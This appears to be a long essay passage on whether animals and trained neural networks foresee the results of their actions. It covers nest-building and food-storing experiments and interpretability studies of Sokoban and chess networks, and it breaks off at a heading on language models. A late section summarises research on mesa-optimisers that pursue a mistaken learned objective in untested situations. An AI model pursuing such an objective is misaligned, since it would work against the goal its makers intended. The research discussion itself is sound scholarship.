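These experiments show that a parent can do better the second time without any expectation of young. Finding that James's hen sits more readily on her second nest would therefore not be enough to show that she expects chicks. Doves may still learn something from raising squabs. With 15 pairs in a group, Michel could easily have missed a small effect, and a week of injections might have hidden one.

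### Care without having been a parent

Domestic cocks take no part in raising chicks, and some kill chicks that are shut in with them. Yet according to Lehrman's chapter in Young, prolactin injections made cocks cluck to chicks, shelter them under their wings and lead them to food. No dose made the cocks sit on eggs. Confining a cock with chicks could also make him care for them, and researchers found no rise in prolactin in birds that became parental this way.

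A bird can therefore care for chicks without having gone through the stages that normally come first. This suggests that chicks can trigger the behaviour directly in a bird in a suitable state, rather than each act depending on the bird's place in a single stored sequence.

Virgin female rats usually avoid or ignore newborn pups at first, but Rosenblatt found that after several days of living with pups, many begin to carry them to a nest, lick them and crouch over them as though nursing. Females whose ovaries have been removed do the same, so the behaviour does not require the hormones of pregnancy. Those hormones do explain why a rat that has just given birth usually cares for her pups at once.

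A virgin rat has no young of her own to foresee. Over several days, the smell and movement of pups might frighten her less, and she might then be attracted enough to approach them. She may also learn what happens when she licks or carries a pup, but that would let her foresee the next few seconds at most.

Neuroscientists have since linked some parts of parental care to different groups of neurons in the mouse brain. These neurons are in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus, and contain a signalling molecule called galanin. Each group connects to a different part of the brain. In 2018, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported that stimulating one group made mice groom pups more, while stimulating another made them more willing to cross a barrier to reach pups.

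Researchers can strengthen one part of a parent's care without strengthening the rest, which fits the view that the parent has separate impulses. This does not rule out a representation of the result, because a brain could use the same representation to direct several separately controlled acts. The mouse that crosses the barrier might well represent the pups on the other side, but it could cross without representing what will become of them.

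### Cuckoos, cowbirds and their hosts

Some birds lay in other birds' nests and leave the owners to rear the young. Schneider thought that the sight of a suitable nest stimulates a cuckoo to lay, and Lehrman's chapter includes some support for this. Chance took eggs from the nests of a European cuckoo's hosts so that the hosts built and laid again. This made host nests available for much longer, and cuckoos that normally laid five to seven eggs laid 20 to 25.

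The American cowbird prepares for longer. Hann saw females watch other birds build nests, visit the nests while the owners were away, and lay four or five days after they began watching. He suggested that the sight of a host building makes the cowbird's eggs develop. Other researchers found that cowbirds lay in groups of three to five eggs with a rest in between, so a female may instead look for nests because she already has eggs developing.

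In either case, a cowbird that returns to a nest she found earlier probably remembers a place she cannot see, as Schneider thought his hamster did. She might even anticipate laying there. Supposing that she anticipates the host feeding her chick, which she does not stay to rear, would be a much larger step.

A host bird may feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown the host's own young out of the nest. An impulse to put food into any gaping mouth would explain this without foresight. But a host that expected to raise a brood might make the same mistake if it could not tell its own chicks from others. The behaviour is good evidence that such hosts recognise chicks poorly, but it does little to show whether they foresee anything.

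Other hosts throw out foreign eggs, which prevents a loss that would come after hatching. Lehtonen and colleagues report that hosts can combine several sources of information when deciding whether to reject an egg, and that some count the eggs they have laid. Counting and comparing are more demanding than responding to anything egg-shaped, but a host could still reject an egg because it did not match a standard for her own eggs, without any idea of a cuckoo chick. Selection would favour such a host because her own chicks would survive more often.

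An experimenter could look for foresight by giving hosts an unfamiliar kind of egg and letting them see what hatches. The chick would harm the brood in one group of nests but not in another. If the hosts have foresight, only those in the first group should reject that kind of egg the next time. They would have to connect the egg with harm that came days later, but rejecting it would still not show that they pictured the chick when they threw the egg out.

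### Adjusting care to conditions

Parent birds also adjust incubation to the temperature. When the air is at about 32°C, the graceful warbler covers her eggs for 9 per cent of the time, but when it is between 16 and 21°C, she covers them for 57 per cent. Baerends tested herring gulls by running water of different temperatures through artificial eggs. When the eggs were too warm or too cold, the gulls panted or shivered, shifted the eggs, settled again and worked on the nest.

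The gulls had several ways of correcting the same fault, which suggests that they have a standard for how warm an egg should feel. They could compare the egg with that standard at every moment without needing a representation of the chick. The male *Alectura*, an Australian bird that incubates eggs in a mound of rotting plants, seems to control the temperature in a similar way. He digs a hole in the mound and pushes his bare head into it, apparently to test the heat, then adds plants if the mound is too cool or removes some if it is too hot.

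His task is a little harder than the gull's because fresh plants take time to rot. A male that kept adding material until the mound felt warm enough might overheat it later. He could avoid this by anticipating the delayed warmth, or by adding a little and waiting before he checks again. Measuring how much he adds before the temperature changes might show which he does.

A stronger case for foresight comes from the three-spined stickleback, a fish whose males build the nest and fan water over the eggs. Lehtonen and colleagues report that when an egg-eating shrimp was present, males were less likely to start a nest, fanned less and defended their territories less. They suggest that the males take account of the future risk to their eggs. A male that has not begun to build has no eggs yet, so the danger to them is at least one stage away.

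But the shrimp itself is already there. If males that built beside egg-eating shrimps usually lost their eggs, selection could have made the sight or smell of a shrimp reduce the urge to build. The male would then be responding to the shrimp without representing the later danger to his eggs. Researchers could test this by letting some males see a harmless animal, new to their species, near eggs that then disappeared. If those males later refused to build near the animal, an inherited response to it could not explain their refusal, though they might only have learnt to avoid it.

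## Whether experienced builders act for the sake of results

If a stickleback saw an animal beside eggs as they disappeared and later refused to build near that animal, it would be using past events to guide its next breeding attempt. Researchers have looked for similar learning in nest-building birds by comparing the later nests of pairs that raised young with those of pairs that failed. If James was right that a second performance includes some expectation of the result, the outcome of the first attempt should affect the next one.

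### Keeping to what worked

Muth and Healy (2011), in *The role of adult experience in nest building in the zebra finch*, tested whether males come to prefer the colour of a successful nest. They offered each male green and brown hay and watched which colour he took to his nest box on his first ten trips. According to *Building on experience*, Muth's own article in Scientific American, almost every male took ten strands of the same colour, usually green. Each pair then built a whole nest in a single colour, either the male's favourite or the other one. The experimenters removed the eggs from half the pairs and let the rest raise chicks.

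Males that had built with their favourite colour still preferred it afterwards, whether they had raised chicks or lost the eggs. Males that had built with the other colour came to prefer it only if they had raised chicks in that nest. Using a colour was therefore not enough to change a male's preference. *Social learning about construction behaviour via an artefact* points out that a male's first preference may weaken with time, whether or not he raises chicks. But fading alone would leave him indifferent, and the males that raised chicks in a nest of the other colour came to prefer that colour.

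Successful pairs might also have become more attached to a colour because they lived with the nest for longer. Camacho-Alpízar, Eckersley and colleagues (2021), in *If it ain’t broke don’t fix it*, controlled for this in an experiment with 27 pairs of zebra finches. All the pairs built their first nest from coconut fibre. Fourteen raised chicks, and the experimenters took the eggs from the other 13 a week after incubation began. They left the failed pairs' nests in place for as long as the successful pairs' nests. For the second nest, every pair could use coconut fibre or white cotton string, which was new to them.

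The typical successful pair used all of the first batch of fibre but only 43 per cent of the string, while the typical failed pair used 72 per cent of the fibre and 46 per cent of the string. Failure did not make the birds use more of the new string. In total, successful pairs used an average of 22.9 grams of fibre and failed pairs 17.5 grams. That is a large difference, about one standard deviation, but with so few pairs the true effect could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.85 standard deviations. Both groups also finished their second nests about two days faster than their first, so practice helped regardless of the result.

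The experimenters had chosen which pairs would lose their eggs, so the fibre did not cause the losses. The failed pairs still used less of it, which suggests that they associated the fibre with the loss without knowing what had caused the loss. However, a bird with foresight could make the same mistake.

Finches sometimes use more material after a failure. Edwards, Shoot and colleagues (2020), in *It's not all about temperature*, found that pairs that had failed used more string for their second nest, while successful pairs used the same amount as before. Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues suggest that the cause of failure may matter, because they had imitated a predator by taking eggs, whereas the pairs in the other experiment had failed without interference.

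### String that is easier to build with

A builder can also learn from how a material behaves, long before there are eggs. Bailey, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Physical cognition*, gave 24 pairs of zebra finches, none of which had bred before, 100 pieces of either stiff or flexible string. The two kinds differed only slightly. When a 15-centimetre piece hung over a wire, its ends were 12.5 centimetres apart if it was stiff and 11.5 if it was flexible. After the males had built with one kind, the researchers offered them 25 pieces of each and recorded their first ten choices.

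The 13 males that had started with flexible string chose the stiff string 88 per cent of the time. The 11 that had started with stiff string showed no preference, choosing it 49 per cent of the time. All the pairs then built a complete nest with one kind or the other. After that, the males chose stiff string 89 per cent of the time on average, up from 70 per cent, and the preference had grown most in males that had used the most pieces.

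The University of St Andrews' *Bird-brain DIY* says that stiff string was more effective because a typical nest took about 400 pieces of it, against about 700 of flexible string. Bailey and colleagues' published figures are less clear-cut. Males used an average of 469 pieces of stiff string before a roof appeared, compared with 800 of flexible string, but only 14 males built a roof and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. For complete nests of all shapes, the averages were 607 and 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

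Unlike the preference for a colour, the preference for stiff string did not depend on raising chicks. Males that had raised chicks chose it 88 per cent of the time, and those that had failed chose it 92 per cent. The males must have learnt from something that happened while they were building, such as whether a piece stayed where they put it. At most, this would let a male foresee how his next action would change the part of the nest he was working on.

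The males that had started with flexible string preferred stiff string, which they had not yet built with, so past success with it cannot explain their first choices. They might have expected stiff string to hold better. But if flexible string had kept slipping, they might have become less inclined to pick it up, until almost any other string was more attractive. They could also have learnt a little about stiff string during the ten choices.

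### Blue tits from one year to the next

A wild blue tit usually waits a year between nests, so it has to retain anything it learns from the first for much longer than a laboratory finch does. The female builds alone, making a base of moss and grass and then adding fur and feathers, which insulate the eggs. The same four researchers published two studies of blue tits in nest boxes around St Andrews in Scotland.

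Alexander, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Previous reproductive success informs nest-building decisions*, photographed the nests every two days during building. They analysed 767 photographs of 62 nests, two built by each of 31 females, and estimated how much of the surface was fur or feathers. Females that had raised chicks the year before added insulation early and quickly, much as first-time builders did. Females that had raised none added it slowly at first and then rapidly near the end.

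Past success or failure therefore predicted how fast a female added insulation, but only ten of the nests followed a failure. Previously unsuccessful females were also slower to add it, whereas we would expect a female that had learnt her last nest was too cold to add it sooner. Alexander and colleagues report that the previously unsuccessful females that did add it sooner raised more chicks the second time. However, their statistical model gave no significant evidence that the link between the speed of adding insulation and the number of fledglings depended on past success. A female in poor condition might also build slowly and raise few chicks in both years, without having learnt anything from the first.

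Chapman, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The role of personal reproductive experience on nest building*, took nests apart after the breeding season and weighed the materials. They compared 111 nests with those the same females had built the year before. They expected more insulation from females that had previously bred unsuccessfully, but those females used about the same weight as before, though it made up a larger share of the nest. Successful females were more likely to reduce the weight of insulation, mostly by using less fur.

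In both studies, a female's last result helps to predict her next nest, but the studies differ on which females change. Successful females repeated what they had done in the photographed nests but used less insulation in the weighed nests. Both findings could be correct, because photographs show how quickly insulation covers the surface but not how deep it is. A female could cover her nest just as early with a thinner layer. The studies also used some of the same birds in overlapping years, so neither is an independent check on the other.

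Chapman and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that blue tits learn how well a nest design works. But chance could produce a similar pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that every female's nests vary at random around an average of six grams of insulation, and that better-insulated nests are more likely to succeed. In one year, the successful nests might average 6.5 grams and the failed ones five. The next year, both groups of females would average about six. The successful females would seem to have cut back and the others to have added more, although none had learnt anything. Chapman and colleagues did find that nests with more insulation were more successful, so chance could explain at least part of their result.

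Failed females also seemed more likely to move to another box (about 71 per cent did, compared with 46 per cent of successful females), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Moving did not improve their success. Many of the females that moved had a new mate, usually because the old one had apparently died, so the loss of a mate may explain some of the moves.

Other species may respond differently. Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, notes that mountain chickadees, which are related to blue tits, do not seem to change their nest size after a success or failure. She warns that researchers have studied too few species to generalise.

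### Two learners that choose the same string

The finches clearly learn from results, but this could be model-free learning, which only strengthens acts that have succeeded, as with Russell's cat and the latch. Only model-based choice involves foresight. In this kind of choice, the animal stores what each act leads to and chooses by how much it now wants each result.

Suppose a male finch always builds a roofed nest with stiff string and an open nest with flexible string. A roofed nest is worth 10 to him and an open one 4. These numbers and the learning rule below are invented.

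A model-free male starts with a score of zero for each string. Each time he builds a nest, the score of the string he used moves halfway towards the value of the result. Over three nests with each string, the score for stiff string rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, while the score for flexible string rises to 2, then 3, then 3.5. He then chooses stiff string because it has the higher score, but he has no record of roofs.

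A model-based male remembers that stiff string leads to a roof and flexible string to an open nest. He compares 10 for the roof with 4 for the open nest and also chooses stiff string.

Now suppose the weather turns very hot. Before building again, both males spend time in ready-made roofed nests and find them unbearable, so a roofed nest is now worth 0. An open nest is still worth 4.

| | Stiff string | Flexible string | Choice |
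|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free male before the heat | 8.75 | 3.5 | Stiff |
| Model-based male before the heat | 10 | 4 | Stiff |
| Model-free male after the heat | 8.75 | 3.5 | Stiff |
| Model-based male after the heat | 0 | 4 | Flexible |

The model-based male switches to flexible string at once, but the model-free male keeps building with stiff string because sitting in someone else's nest has not changed the score of any string. One bad nest of his own lowers stiff string's score to about 4.4, which is still higher than flexible string's 3.5. He switches only after a second bad nest lowers it to about 2.2.

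An observer who watched the two males only before the heat could not have told them apart, however many nests they had built.

### Rats and spoiled pellets

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment that distinguishes these two kinds of control in rats. In this kind of test, called outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a result less valuable and then checks whether the animal still acts to get it.

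Adams and Dickinson's rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. Later, with no lever available, the experimenters fed some rats the pellets they had earned and others the free ones, then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rats learnt to avoid the kind they had been fed before the injection. Adams and Dickinson then gave the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

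Rats that had learnt to avoid the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had learnt to avoid the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have learnt during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because no pellets arrived. The rats that pressed less seem to have combined what they had learnt separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were bad. If pressing had been only a strengthened response to the lever, the two groups should have pressed equally.

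The next year, Adams reported that more training could remove this effect. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the pellets had become unpleasant, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. The overtrained rats had also learnt to avoid the pellets, so their pressing had apparently become a habit that no longer depended on what it produced. In later experiments, however, rats with long practice at two actions that earned different foods could still adjust when one of the foods lost its value.

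Overtraining complicates James's idea that an instinctive act stops being blind once an animal has repeated it. A little practice might teach an animal to expect the result of an act, but much more practice might let it act out of habit, without using that expectation. A long-tailed tit brings so many feathers to a nest that she could form such a habit before she finishes her first one.

### The missing test in nest-builders

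None of the experiments on finches and blue tits is an outcome devaluation test. The birds experienced success or failure in nests they had built themselves, so the result could have directly changed their attraction to the material. Healy's review discusses many studies of how breeding success affects later nests but does not describe a devaluation test, and there may not be one.

The experiment by Edwards and colleagues comes closest, although they designed it for another purpose. According to Healy, finches building their first nest used more string in a room at 14°C than in one at 30°C, and nests with more string were warmer. Some pairs then moved to the other temperature for their second nest. If a male used string for the sake of warmth, we might expect him to use less after moving to the hot room. But pairs that had raised young used about as much string as before, whichever temperature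 they were in.

This looks more like repeating a successful act than choosing a result. However, Healy reports that at both temperatures, pairs that used more string were more likely to produce young, so a male in the hot room may have had no good reason to use less. He might also not have learnt that more string makes a nest warmer, in which case he could not have used that fact even if he was capable of model-based choice.

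A better test could follow the numerical example. Experimenters would let males build with two kinds of string, each of which led to a different sort of nest. They would then make one sort of nest unpleasant while the birds had no string. Next, they would offer a few pieces of each string, too few to finish a nest, and record the first choices. A male that immediately avoided the string that led to the unpleasant nest would be using a representation of the finished nest to choose. If he kept choosing that string, he might have no such representation, or he might have one but be acting from habit, like the overtrained rats.

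Even a positive result would show foresight only of the nest. To find out whether the male bird also built for the sake of chicks, the experimenters would have to change the value of chicks separately, which would be much harder.

### Breakfast for a scrub-jay

The best-known evidence that birds provide for future needs comes from food storing. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Dickinson and their colleagues at Cambridge published two experiments with western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later. In one experiment, the jays spent alternate mornings in two rooms. They always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not store. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pine nuts and a place in each room to hide them. The jays hid about three times as many in the room where they had gone hungry as in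 the other.

A jay might have hidden nuts in one room only because that room reminded it of hunger, without thinking of the next morning. The second experiment removed the difference in hunger between the rooms by providing breakfast in both, always peanuts in one and dog food in the other. When the jays could store both foods, they tended to put each in the room that usually lacked it.

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis were not convinced that this required foresight, and suggested that jays might just tend to spread different foods evenly between places. Neither room contained the breakfast food when the jays were storing, so they must at least have remembered what each room usually provided. But they could have used that memory to follow the rule "put food where that food has been missing", which refers only to the past. The second experiment rules out hunger as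 the cue but does not fully answer this objection.

A related objection is that animals can act only on what they want now. Also in 2007, Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tested this by feeding jays one food until they lost interest in it. Jays normally store less of such a food, but when the researchers arranged for the birds to want it again by the time they recovered their stores, the jays came to store more of it. They did so only after experiencing this sequence, so recovering the food they wanted might have strengthened the choice directly. The result counts against the view that present appetite controls storing, but it is weaker evidence for foresight.

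Raby's experiments have an advantage over all the work on second nests, because past success could not have reinforced the behaviour. The jays had not stored anything in those rooms before the test. Selection could have given them a rule for spreading food, but they would still have had to apply it using what they had learnt about the rooms and breakfasts. Foresight is therefore a serious possibility, though not the only one.

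The nest data are much weaker evidence for foresight. Successful finches had spent weeks with their chicks in nests of the material they later chose, so the material might have become more attractive to them. The blue tit studies do not clearly show even a learned preference, because the females' condition and chance variation could explain much of what changed.

There is slightly more reason to suspect that builders foresee the immediate results of their actions. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating the role of cognition in nest construction in birds*, Muth gave zebra finches material of two lengths, one of which suited the size of the nest-box entrance better. Nesting birds could choose the right length. A bird that did so before trying either would probably be anticipating how the piece would fit. But the finches' choices and handling changed with experience, so they could also have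 learnt to avoid pieces that got stuck.

Experienced builders could still have foresight. A finch that has raised chicks in brown hay may well expect more chicks when he picks up brown hay again. But he would make the same choice if he merely found brown more attractive than before, and no experiment on nest-builders has yet distinguished between these explanations.

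## Whether trained networks plan or only respond

Nobody can look inside a finch picking up brown hay and see whether he expects chicks. Researchers can come much closer with an artificial neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple connected units. They can record the activity of every unit, change it, and run the network again from the same starting point. They also know what experience the network has had, because they provided it.

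### How reward shapes a network

Suppose a network controls a figure in a computer game. It receives a picture of the board and gives each possible move a probability, and the program picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The network's policy is the rule that turns the picture into probabilities. It depends on the strengths of the connections between units, which start out random, so at first the figure wanders.

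A training program then adjusts the connections. For each move, it adds up the rewards that followed and subtracts an estimate of what the network usually earns from that position. If the estimate was 4 points and the figure then earned 7, the program makes that move more likely in similar positions, by an amount that depends on the surplus of 3. If the figure earned only 1, the program makes the move less likely.

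This is close to Thorndike's law of effect, and it is model-free because the program never requires the network to store what a move leads to. Training can produce a policy of local responses that looks purposeful, as natural selection can in a wasp. But if predicting results helps the figure earn more, the same adjustments can strengthen connections used to predict them. So we can't tell whether a network plans just from knowing how it was trained.

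### A new puzzle is not a first performance

Russell thought that a bird could not foresee the outcome of her first breeding cycle because she had never experienced one. His argument does not apply to a network that trains for a billion moves in games of at most 120 moves, because it plays more than eight million games. A new puzzle may have an unfamiliar arrangement, but the network has encountered the same kinds of outcome many times.

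We could instead compare training with evolution. A network's connections usually stay fixed after training, so it starts a test with only what training has left in it, as a bird starts her first nest with what she has inherited. Even then, Russell's argument would fail if a standard can be inherited, as the zebra finches' songs suggest.

But a network trained on many outcomes need not represent them. Assuming that it must would repeat James's mistake about the hen's second nest. Each game changes the network's connections only slightly, and that change may strengthen a response without storing its result.

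### The key and the door

Imagine a five-by-five grid with a figure in the centre. The figure has to fetch a key from the top left corner and take it to a door in the top right corner. The key and the door are in the same places in every training game.

One network has learnt a reactive policy. Its figure goes up to the edge and then left when it doesn't have the key, and goes right when it does. Another network plans by locating the key and the door, working out a route and following it. Both figures go up two squares, left two and right four, so an observer could watch a million games without being able to tell the networks apart.

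If we move the door to the bottom left corner, the reactive figure collects the key, goes right and ends up in an empty corner. The planner's figure goes down four squares to the door.

Finding the moved door would not prove that a network plans, because the reactive policy "with the key, step towards the door" would find it too. Putting a block in the middle of the left-hand column, between the key and the door, would test for this policy. A figure that only steps towards the door would go down one square and stop, since any other step would take it further away. The planner's figure would go round the block and reach the door in six moves. A reactive policy for following walls might also do this, so each change rules out only some reactive policies.

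### What would count as evidence

Researchers have looked for four main signs of planning in networks:

- *Success in changed conditions.* The network copes with arrangements that differ from those in its training.
- *Readable future moves.* A simple program called a probe can predict later moves from the network's hidden activity, which is the activity of the units between input and output.
- *Altered behaviour after editing.* When researchers change the hidden activity to represent a different future, the network acts accordingly.
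- *Gains from extra computing time.* The network does better if it can run for longer before its first move.

A probe's success is weak evidence by itself. The hidden activity might contain information that the network never uses, or the probe might compute the moves from a description of the board. Editing the activity is more informative because it tests whether the representation helps to cause behaviour, as foresight requires. A search for foresight in a nest-building bird's brain would need the same kind of experiment.

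### Boxes that cannot be pulled

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a figure pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. The figure cannot pull, so one careless push can trap a box in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used rewards to train a network to play the game, without giving it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. The network had a memory that lasted from one move to the next, and its most successful version ran through its three layers three times before each move.

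After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of puzzles that were not in its training set. Another system, with a built-in way of simulating the future, solved 84 per cent. The network had trained on puzzles with four boxes. When there were seven, its success rate fell by 3.5 per cent, while that of a smaller version fell by 18.5 per cent.

Guez and colleagues also made the figure stand still for up to ten steps at the start. This raised the network's success on puzzles of medium difficulty by about 5 per cent, but a simpler network did not improve.

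They deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, and the results could have other explanations. A network that responds well to individual boxes might handle seven boxes with the same responses it uses for four. It might also benefit from waiting because information takes several steps to spread across the board, even if none of that information concerns future moves.

### Looking ahead in chess

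*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inner workings of the network in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. Leela normally combines its network with a separate search through possible moves, but the paper studies the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

This network had learnt to match the results of searches that used an earlier network, rather than learning directly from reward. It could have matched them by looking ahead, or by learning rules of thumb such as favouring a knight move that attacks two pieces at once.

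In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela's network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The network has separate hidden activations for each square, so the researchers could test this one square at a time.

They made a slightly different version of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on a weaker network's. Then they ran the original position again, but replaced the activity for one square with that square's activity from the changed version.

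Across about 22,500 puzzles, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. (The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing a move divided by the chance of not choosing it.) The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37. This comparison excluded the square the researchers had changed and the landing square of the player's first move.

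A probe also identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random connections. Together, the probe and the replacements are good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. They also traced only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported that it considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

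### A checkmate that the network does not play

A network can also look ahead correctly and then choose another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first after an earlier layer but not after the last.

They used the same selection rules to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found similar signs of look-ahead. In one puzzle, cutting a single link that carried information about the later move reduced the probability of the winning first move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The representation was making that move more likely, but not enough for the network to choose it.

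The winning line included a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network preferred a quiet move. Its later layers seemed to favour safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the hidden activity so that the opponent's threats had less effect on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led the network to solve 519 that it had failed before, but to fail 129 that it had solved.

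Caution is probably useful in most games, so training may have made it strong enough to override a correct calculation in unusual positions. An animal might likewise represent a good result and still follow a stronger impulse, so its failure to pursue that result would be poor evidence that it had not foreseen it.

### Routes inside the Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a Sokoban network of the kind Guez and colleagues had designed. They trained probes to predict whether the figure would later step onto each square of the board, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square, and which way. The probes did far better with the network's hidden activity than with the board alone.

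When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over the first few steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network began with a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one.

They then edited these routes in 200 puzzles where the figure could take either a short path or a long one. They changed the hidden activity to mark the short path as one the figure would never use and to point the figure towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the figure solved the puzzle by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for random edits of about the same size. In puzzles with a short and a long route for a box, the rates were 80.6 per cent for the targeted edits and 4 per cent for the random ones.

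Bush and colleagues also changed the maze during play, much as we moved the door. In all five published examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the network planned another route. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it changed its plan in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. The examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a system can have a plan and still fail to respond to a useful change.

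Another of their tests helps to explain why waiting improves performance. They put a target at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, with a box beside it. Pushing the box onto the target brings an immediate reward but blocks the way to another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half of these puzzles, the network needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, one for six squares, two for ten and three for 14.

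In the examples where Bush and colleagues read the network's hidden activity, they could see a planned path growing back from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the network changed its plan and moved the first box out of the way. The extra time it took on longer corridors was therefore probably helping it to plan. The extra time alone would not show this, because we would expect longer corridors to take more time if information of any kind had to travel along them.

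The network can also gain time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the figure sometimes walks in circles before making a move it can't undo. The planned routes change 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. An observer might think the figure looks like Russell's caged cat, although the network is improving a plan.

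Taufeeque and colleagues' probe could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. But editing was less effective in ordinary hard puzzles than in the simple ones Bush and colleagues had designed. Even when they counted success in any of three alternative directions, they could redirect a box only 82.5 per cent of the time and the figure that pushes the boxes 20.7 per cent. The network's plan seems to be mainly about the boxes.

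### How local steps build a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network makes its plans. Its hidden activity includes maps of the board, which they call channels. Many of these stand for a direction, so high activity on a square of the "right" map means a box on that square will go right.

They identified 59 channels that held planned paths and 37 that did not. Repeatedly erasing what the first group had stored from the previous step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the second group reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

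Connections between neighbouring squares extend each path a little at a time. A wall produces negative activity, which can spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths lead away from the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. When the researchers made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

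Each of these steps is as local as the rules that Theraulaz and Bonabeau's simulated builders follow. Those builders work only on the nest, but the Sokoban network builds a path in its hidden activity before any box has moved along it, and the path then guides the figure. By the definition used here, that is foresight of where the boxes will go. So a system can have foresight even if each of its parts responds only to neighbouring parts.

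Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case, because each part of the network's memory corresponds to a square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connection in four other networks they trained separately, but all had the same design. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of a different design, though they say it is still unclear whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

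### Optimised and optimising systems

Evidence that a network plans raises the further question of what it plans for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a system that has been optimised and one that is itself an optimiser. An optimiser searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap holds water well because a person searched for a good design, but the cap does not search for anything. Training is a search through possible networks, and the network it produces may be like the bottle cap or may itself be an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser.

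The distinction matters most when conditions change. Suppose our key-and-door planner has learnt to aim for the top right corner, because the door was always there. In training, it gets just as much reward as it would by aiming for the door. After we move the door, both the planner's figure and the reactive figure take the key to the empty corner. But if we put blocks in the way, the reactive figure gets stuck, while the planner's figure goes round them and still reaches the wrong place.

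A system that searches for ways to achieve a mistaken objective can keep achieving it in situations that its trainers never tested, whereas a mistaken response may do little harm if it soon fails. Hubinger and colleagues therefore ask what objective a learned optimiser will have and how its makers can align that objective with the one they intended.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the Sokoban network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because they found no representation of each plan's value. In their 2025 paper, they argue instead that the network is a mesa-optimiser, because competing paths suppress one another and the activity along a path works rather like an estimate of its value.

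The network seems to choose between paths, so calling this a search is reasonable. It is less clear that the network represents an objective. The training reward includes a small penalty for every step, but the activity along a path does not reflect the path's length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because, as paths grow, shorter ones connect a box to a target sooner, so it need not compare their lengths.

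Foresight does not require an optimiser in this sense. If the network formed only one path and never compared it with another, that path could still represent where a box was going and help get it there.

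## Evidence of planning inside language models

A Sokoban network can mark out routes in its hidden activity because its world is a board. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works only with text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most of the training adjusts the network's connections so that it predicts the next token in human writing more accurately.

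A language model could improvise the second line of a rhyming couplet, producing each word from the words before it without representing any later word, and finding a rhyme only at the end of the line. It could also represent the rhyme from the start and write a line that leads up to it, and both methods could produce the same line. The model can reuse its hidden activity from each earlier token through a mechanism called attention, so a plan formed at the end of the first line could affect every word of the second.

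### An article that depends on a later word

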